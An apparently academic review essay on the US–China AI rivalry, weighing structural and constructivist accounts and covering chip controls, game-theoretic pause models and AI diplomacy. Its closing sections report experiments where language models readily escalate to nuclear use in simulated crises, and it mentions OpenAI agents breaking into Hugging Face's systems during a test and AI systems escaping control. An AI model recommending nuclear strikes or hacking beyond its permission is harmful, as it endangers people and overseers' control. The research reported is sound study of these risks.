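Chinese official language in 2026 gives some support to the view that the race is a fiction. China's Five-Year Plan, released in March, commits it only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The state's main planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI also suggests something more modest, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

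Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. But by the time of Transformer's article, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will achieve it and thinks a system must be able to act in the physical world.

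China's public plans are weak evidence that it is not racing, because a government racing in secret would have reason to publish cautious plans. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power into one national project, and this is stronger evidence because an attempt at AGI on the American model would probably require such a project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

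China's restraint may reflect a shortage of chips more than a different view of AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that China's strategy suits a country with plenty of industry and data but fewer advanced chips. If the shortage is the main reason, China has not necessarily decided against racing and might do so once it had enough chips.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

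OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that its success made people in China fear that they were losing ground in technology and strategy. Officials also worried about its effect on ideology and regime security. The government regulated such systems to protect stability at home while pushing Chinese companies to build their own. DeepSeek's success then caused similar anxiety in the United States, and the competition intensified.

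The sequence looks like a security dilemma, since OpenAI had not built ChatGPT to threaten China. But both sides reacted more to working systems than to speeches, which fits realism. Shared ideas help explain the form the reaction took. A chatbot that discusses politics freely threatens a government that censors political discussion, but it would not have made a government that allows such discussion, such as Norway's, fear for its survival.

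### The case for a structural explanation

A realist can accept everything in the lobbying record and still explain the rivalry by power and technology. AI has obvious military uses. Russia and Ukraine already deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without a human's explicit permission. Chinese military writers call future combat "intelligentized warfare" and treat it as central to competition among major powers. Two strong states that distrusted each other would want such weapons even if nobody had ever described their rivalry as a "race".

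Chip controls also have effects of their own. Washington's 2022 restrictions on sales gave China a reason to make its own chips, whatever Americans called the contest. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tougher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. A constructivist can reply that the controls came partly from belief in a race to AGI. That may be true, but the controls could outlast that belief, and the factories China builds in response would too.

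The most important structural argument is that the country that leads the race might gain a lasting advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. In this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, progress speeds up, and the leader's advantage grows because it has the best systems. It then uses them to design new weapons and defences until it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The argument also assumes that the leader can control the systems it has built.

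A short lead could come to matter more if AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader always stays four months ahead. If the capability of AI systems doubles every four months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, a four-month lead makes them sixteen times as capable.

Leads in AI have been short so far. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader's progress can even help its rivals, because it shows them what works. Rivals can also learn by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic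 says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil its models. Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads last, since countries have kept theirs in advanced chipmaking equipment and stealth aircraft for decades.

This evidence weakens the dominance doctrine but does not refute it, because the doctrine concerns a period of faster progress, when a few months would matter more. The evidence also weakens another common criticism of the race narrative, that Americans exaggerate the threat because China is far behind. Some of the works that He and Heeks review make this criticism, and one counts 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones. If Abiri's figures are right, however, China is close behind, and a realist would expect a close rival to cause more alarm than a distant one.

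Rendall, who earlier tried to repair Waltz's theory of selection, takes the structural danger seriously. He and his co-authors note that states have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They question whether AI would cause one, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

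Nobody has yet built a system that could disarm a nuclear power, so the danger can affect policy today only through what leaders expect. Even the structural explanation therefore depends on beliefs. This is not a problem for realists, because Copeland's theory also rests on fears about future power. The two sides disagree about whether those fears are based on the evidence or on a story that officials have heard many times. Rendall and colleagues come close to the constructivist view when they say that China is not visibly racing now but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold.

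### Does the rivalry come from China's aims?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject both the structural and the constructivist explanation. They argue that the United States and China want fundamentally different world orders, and that AI is a means of getting them. As evidence they cite Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan and a record of avoiding the obligations in trade agreements. They also point to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude against about thirty targets. They want Washington to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and talent. (Claude also wrote most of their section on the state of the technology, as they disclose.)

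They see China as what the earlier debate called an aggressor state. Their explanation is less like Waltz's than it first seems, because Waltz thinks even two states that want only safety would compete. They treat Chinese aims as given, while Wendt would ask where those aims came from and whether a policy of denial will harden them.

If Dodge and Hochberg are right, calmer language in Washington would change little and might make Americans less wary. China's conduct towards Taiwan and its cyber-espionage are good reasons for distrust. But they are not evidence that China is racing to reach superintelligence first, because a government can want Taiwan and spy on companies without trying to do that.

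### Does policy follow rhetoric or capability?

If material capability drives the rivalry, we should expect governments to tighten their policies as the other side's systems improve. If the narrative of a race drives it, policy should change when officials' beliefs about the race change, even if the systems stay the same.

The timing of these policies is mixed evidence that ideas drove them. Biden's chip controls came the month before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field expected AI to advance so fast. That suggests officials acted on expectations, although a prudent realist would also have acted early. China's measures on generative AI and the American alarm about DeepSeek each followed the success of a real product.

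American policy after DeepSeek fits neither account in its simple form. DeepSeek had shown that China was close behind, and in July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". China's capability and Washington's rhetoric should both have led to stricter export controls. Instead the administration let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

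The sales make more sense if the administration had changed its idea of victory. A government that expects the first country with AGI to rule the world should sell its rival nothing, but one that measures success by market share should sell as much as it safely can. This supports Wendt's argument that shared standards define success, since the policy changed with the standard even though the contest was still called by the same name. Nvidia's lobbying is a simpler explanation, but the two are hard to separate because the company also promoted the new standard.

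In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. By July 2026, according to Dodge and Hochberg, actual investment was well behind the announcement. Most of the money for AI in the United States comes from private firms, which compete with one another and would want to build data centres even if China had no AI industry. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can drive such races as much as real strategic need.

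### Would an ally's progress cause the same alarm?

Wendt's comparison of British and North Korean warheads suggests another test. If capability alone causes alarm, an AI breakthrough in Britain or Japan should worry American officials about as much as one in China.

American export policy has distinguished friends from rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen allies and partners buy advanced chips almost freely, barred sales to China and Russia, and limited sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took full effect. The rule supports Wendt, though imperfectly, because Poland and Israel faced limits despite being close to Washington.

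The test is hard to complete because no American ally has a comparable AI industry. The French company Mistral has released capable models since 2023 without causing a panic in Washington, but it has never seemed close to overtaking the leading American firms.

Japan in the 1980s is a better comparison, because it overtook the United States in memory chips. Many Americans were alarmed despite the two countries' friendship, and He and Heeks cite research that finds parallels between American language about Japan then and about China now. In 1987 Washington put tariffs of 100 per cent on some Japanese electronics. But in the same years it was urging Japan to spend more on its armed forces, which it would hardly have asked of an enemy. Japan's capability seems to explain why Americans worried, and its identity as a friend why they treated the problem as one of trade instead of war.

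The allies' behaviour also counts against a purely structural explanation. Japan and South Korea are much nearer to China than the United States is, yet both have been reluctant to fully support American export controls. Their companies sell a great deal to China, so commercial interest could explain their reluctance even if they see the threat the same way the United States does.

### How deeply does each side hold the narrative?

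Wendt argues that states can accept an idea because they are forced to, because it benefits them, or because they think it is right. These three degrees of internalization can also describe how people accept the idea of an AI race. American companies accept it mostly because it benefits them. They use it when it helps them win contracts or avoid rules, and Nvidia redefined winning the race in a way that allowed it to keep its Chinese customers.

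American politicians hold the narrative more deeply. It survived the change from Biden to Trump, and leading figures in both parties repeat it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, uses it to argue against regulation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind on AI will "fall behind everywhere". The administration's plan compares the contest to the space race, a story many Americans are proud of. Graham Webster of Stanford University says that Americans treat the pursuit of AGI as a heroic story in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era, and that he sees little of this in China.

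The narrative has therefore begun to become part of American identity. But if Americans see the race as part of who they are, they should be willing to make sacrifices for it, and Washington has sold advanced chips to the country it says it must beat. The United States also doesn't need China as an enemy in the way some scholars think the Cold War superpowers needed each other, since American AI companies could make money if the two countries were on friendlier terms.

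In China, compulsion seems to matter more. American controls gave Chinese firms little choice but to seek their own supplies, and the government would probably want them to do so even if it had no interest in superintelligence. Presenting AI as a matter of national security also helps Beijing direct local governments and companies. But Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a new cold war and blame it on political forces in the United States.

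National identity may still influence the race. The wish to regain China's former standing is much older than AI, and China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 fits it well. So far, Chinese leaders have tied that wish more to technology and industry in general than to a race for superintelligence.

American rhetoric could change this by weakening the Chinese officials and scholars who favour caution. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this opening made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it describes American rhetoric affecting a debate within China, which is the step in the constructivist argument that is hardest to observe from outside.

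## Could a shared danger from AI make rival states restrain themselves?

Common fate, one of Wendt's four causes of change, gives rivals a reason for restraint even if they dislike each other. Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly in September 1987 that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. Some researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be a danger of this kind. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of such a system, the harm would probably reach both countries.

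But unlike an alien invasion, the danger from superintelligence would be one that states create themselves by building it. Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because each state can reduce the danger by holding back but may hope to gain if its rival holds back and it does not.

### A race that both sides could lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that in an AI race between the United States and China, either country could lose, the race could lead to war, and both could lose control of what they had built. They warn that the United States could provoke a race and then lose it.

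War could come from faster decisions as well as from a crisis over Taiwan. As weapons speed up, governments may be tempted to let AI decide when to launch them. There is a precedent in the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the leadership. Automation may appeal most to weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One of them might not know that a cyberattack had already damaged its defences.

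The third danger comes from haste, because a race leaves less time for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes joint safety research harder. With many developers, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65 per cent.

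Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued instead in 2024 that the United States should race, because a country with a healthy lead can use some of that time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. Leads have also been short so far, so they may leave little time for safety work.

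One proposal is that states share their safety research even if they agree on nothing else. No state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so helping the rival prevent this is in a state's own interest. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Permissive action links do not make a warhead more powerful, though, whereas methods that make an AI system follow instructions usually also make it more useful, so sharing them could help a rival compete.

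The argument gives both countries good reason to fear a race, but each might still fear pausing alone even more.

### When would a selfish state pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to find out when a state would do better to pause. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely receives 1, and its rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states receive −*C*, so a *C* of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

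Racing is faster but riskier. A system built by a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, and one built by a pausing state has none. If *p* is a state's chance of winning, *s* the chance that its own system would stay under control, and *t* the same chance for its rival's system, its expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*].

Another parameter, σ, reflects uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, a small advantage in capability or speed nearly decides the race. In one of the paper's cases, "informed enemies", *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. Two equally capable states then have even chances if both race or both pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time. The formula gives each state these payoffs:

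| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. The paper calls this world Preemption, and in this case it is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 4, which the paper calls Trust, each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. When *C* is 10, which the paper calls Safe Harmony, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because the extra risk from a second racer outweighs the better chance of winning.

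Two thresholds separate these worlds. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both pause, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, with *s* now fixed at 0.85, its value for a racing state. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and it will pause even if the rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For two equal states, the thresholds change as follows when the winner's advantage shrinks or uncertainty grows.

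| Case | A mutual pause can hold if *C* is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Greater uncertainty favours pausing because a burst of speed then does less to decide who wins.

A clear lead produces a fourth world, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader then prefers to pause on its own once *C* passes about 1.4. But racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, so the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader is the more cautious state, contrary to the usual fear that a leader will exploit its position.

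The thresholds depend on numbers nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster on this scale, but these are opinions about a technology nobody has built. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent rather than 15, two equal enemies would need a *C* of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a mutual pause could hold.

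The model's pause is also milder than a ban. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. The model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, so it doesn't cover the choice facing a state asked to give it up indefinitely. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

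### What would a constructivist add?

In both arguments, two states can pause even if they care nothing about each other (a *w* of zero in the earlier game about restraint and attack). Waltz could accept this, since a state that wants to survive has reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy both it and its rival. The two papers therefore count against the claim that anarchy always rewards competition, but they do not show that states must change how they regard each other before they can hold back.

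Identity can still enter the model through *W*, the winner's advantage, which Roussel and colleagues say depends partly on hostility. Coming second to a friend is less harmful than coming second to an enemy, because a friend is less likely to use its victory against the loser. With σ at 0.1, a mutual pause between equal states can hold at any *C*, even zero, once *W* falls below about 0.39. On this reasoning, the United States and Britain could agree to pause much more easily than the United States and China, even if all three thought superintelligence equally dangerous.

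Whether a state should pause also depends on how much it trusts its rival. In the "informed enemies" case, a state that puts *C* at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will too. At a *C* of 4, it needs to be only 31 per cent sure, so a state needs less trust when the danger is greater. The model doesn't include the source of a state's confidence in its rival. Wendt would look for it in how the two have treated each other.

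A realist could fairly reply that hostility may itself reflect power, and that a government could put *W* near 1 for any country strong enough to dominate it. The paper also counts how quickly a winner could turn its lead into a military advantage, and that speed does not depend on friendship.

### One dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House and agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) covers both the channel and the planned talks.

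The two governments used different names for these talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But soon afterwards a Chinese spokesperson referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

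The American name for the talks makes them sound more ambitious than they are, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two governments are not necessarily negotiating about systems that could escape human control, let alone about a moratorium.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described more modest aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

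Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new chip rules to test a fragile détente.

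The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for the 27th, just before the November deadline, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue takes the stage") on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The dialogue fits well with self-interest. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept competing for another quarter of a century. A channel for reporting accidents likewise requires only that both sides fear an accident. The United States was also willing to tighten its chip rules on China three days before a summit between the two countries.

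### Do governments think the danger is great enough?

Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is growing. They cite polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They also cite Biden's executive order on AI safety and the institutes that several governments set up to test AI systems.

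Some of this evidence is weaker now. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Scientists and voters can become more concerned while the government that has to decide becomes less cautious.

The disagreement became very public in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself. Later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

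He still held this position in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence and calling the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements". In the same week Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban.

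In the model's terms, Trump seems to put *C* much lower than Ansari does, or to think the chance of disaster is small. Such differences also matter between countries. If one of two equal enemies puts *C* at 4 and the other puts it at 1, the second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks the danger is grave. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know *C*, but acknowledge that different beliefs could change the result.

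A common fate has little effect until governments recognize that they share it. Tecumseh faced the same difficulty when he tried to unite Native American nations against settlers, even though the settlers had already taken a great deal of land. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, and officials have reason to question the motives of the American companies that warn about it, because those companies compete with one another and with China.

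### Keeping humans in charge of weapons

States have gone further in agreeing that people should control nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States declared in 2022 that humans would keep control over decisions to use them. In May 2024 an American official invited Russia and China to make the same promise, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a broader understanding, saying that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He insisted that competition over AI would not affect this agreement. But VOA notes that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and Xi's call for human control, as reported in China, did not mention weapons. The agreement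 may be real, but no published text defines a "major" operation or what human involvement requires.

The record of wider declarations is worse:

| Declaration | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

None of these declarations is legally binding. The United States also launched a declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than fifty states have endorsed, though not China or Russia.

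The difference between the nuclear promise and the wider declarations is consistent with self-interest. Few leaders want a machine to decide whether their country fights a nuclear war, so they give up little by making the promise. Rules for drones, targeting and planning would limit weapons that armies want to use. If states give up nothing by following a norm, their compliance is also weak evidence that they have internalized it deeply.

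Human involvement can become a formality, too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the limits are clear. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target, for example, may have no way to check the recommendation.

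### Can restraint last if it rests on advantage?

A state that pauses has to know whether its rival is pausing too. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors could watch the gate of a Soviet missile factory and count what came out. Inspectors could also look for large data centres and measure their power use, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a centre was training a forbidden system or serving ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring a ban requires. They add that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could hardly track.

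Without inspections, a shared danger may not be enough to restrain rival states. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but its scientists secretly expanded their weapons programme for years afterwards. Both superpowers had reason to fear epidemics that could cross borders, but the treaty provided no way to check compliance.

Restraint can also end without any cheating if the states' calculations change. Suppose two equal enemies put *C* at 2. With a 15 per cent risk from racing, a mutual pause can hold. If safety research then cuts the risk to 5 per cent, each does better to race, even if the other pauses. Racing would be sensible if the research had really made it safer and both states understood the remaining risk, but very dangerous if they only believed it was safer. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar in a longer game, where a state would pause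 only until further gains in safety were worth less than getting ahead of its rival.

For this reason a constructivist would want states to come to see reckless development as wrong as well as unprofitable. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that this happened with nuclear weapons. American leaders did not use them in Vietnam, although North Vietnam could not have replied in kind, and she finds that moral revulsion and fear of condemnation influenced them. Fear of Chinese or Soviet intervention may have mattered as well, so the case does not show the effect of the moral taboo alone. But it suggests that states that first hold back out of self-interest can later have other reasons to do so.

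That taboo grew after people saw the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has so far produced much smaller warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Trump and Xi agreed on their incident channel about two months later, although there is no public evidence that the break-in prompted this. The break-in did not persuade Trump that the United States should slow down.

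## Would AI systems weaken the norms and identities that restrain states?

A norm restrains a state only through people, such as the officer who objects to an order or the minister who rules out an option. AI could change which people matter and what they believe. A language model could advise a government in a crisis or talk with millions of its citizens, and AI could do work that governments now need citizens to do. States might become more or less restrained as a result, even though there would still be no government above them.

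### Who holds the nuclear taboo?

Most of the relevant experiments concern nuclear weapons. Tannenwald uses the term "nuclear taboo" for the shared expectation that states will not use them first. She found revulsion and fear of condemnation in the Vietnam case, and she also argues that officials eventually stop treating nuclear weapons like other weapons. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who did not share the taboo, told colleagues that they had to remove it, so it was already an obstacle to policy eight years after Hiroshima.

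Ordinary people seem to hold the taboo more weakly. In a 2013 experiment, the political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a Syrian laboratory, which the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both options had a 90 per cent chance of success, about one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

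Answering a survey has no consequences, and voters do not decide on nuclear strikes. But if the public's objection is mostly practical, the taboo must depend more on officials and on their fear of how other governments would react. It would then matter a good deal if officials began to rely on an AI adviser that recommended nuclear strikes more readily than they would.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

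In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead opposing nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear action more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

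In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76 per cent at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident made GPT-5.2's chosen action more severe. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

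Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not impede the models. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear use as a practical matter. GPT-5.2 was more restrained and described its strikes as limited to military targets, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In Wendt's terms, restraint that ends when it becomes a disadvantage looks more like self-interest than legitimacy, although a trained model does not accept a norm in the way an official does.

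The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and won if it gained enough. Nobody in the game could condemn nuclear use, desert an ally over it or vote a leader out. One briefing described the opponent as an imperialist power, and the other described it as ideologically driven and unpredictable. The game therefore started with two hostile states and left out most of what Tannenwald thinks sustains the taboo. It shows that these models will use nuclear weapons when the rules reward it, but not what they would do if breaking the norm brought social penalties.

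Payne also treats the games as evidence against structural realism. In one crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. In the same crisis, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The outcome depended on which models were playing as well as on the balance of forces.

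Waltz could accept this, since he expected imprudent states to suffer. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against the other models without a deadline. As Payne says, these losses fit the realist prediction that others will exploit a restrained state. But the other models could exploit GPT-5.2 so easily because the rules rewarded whoever escalated further.

### Why did another test find so little nuclear use?

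Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent, depending on the model.

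Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, while the benchmark's 2 per cent is a share of single answers, so the two results are closer than they look. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players chose on each turn. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of such games would include nuclear use. Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per choice. Real choices are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but even a small chance per choice can add up over a long crisis.

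The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. Payne's models had to win a contest that earlier moves had already made violent, while the benchmark asked for one recommendation and had no score. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Payne's tournament. A replication would have to vary the scoring and the hostile briefings separately to show how much each matters.

The benchmark also shows that such advice is unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. A minister who consulted the model twice could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to do something much milder the second.

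Jensen and colleagues also changed the name of the state the model was advising while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in about 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. What a model has learned about a state therefore affects its advice. The gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than prejudice, and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The scenarios left out present-day alliances, so they do not show whether models would advise a state differently about a friend than about an enemy.

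Results from classroom exercises are milder. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and choices that American students had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability. But every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, so their peaceful language was a poor guide to how far they would escalate. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

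### Can a language carry a norm?

A model trained on what people have written may also learn their norms. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), which presents a tool for simulating societies, cites Wendt's 1992 article and describes a language model as a product of the culture it came from. On this view, a model trained on many languages might give different advice in each.

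Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or morality. Even when the state was certain to win without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones.

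Touchent then tested the language of the question separately from the language the model had to reason in. The rates below are for Claude Sonnet when victory was already certain.

| Language of the question | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

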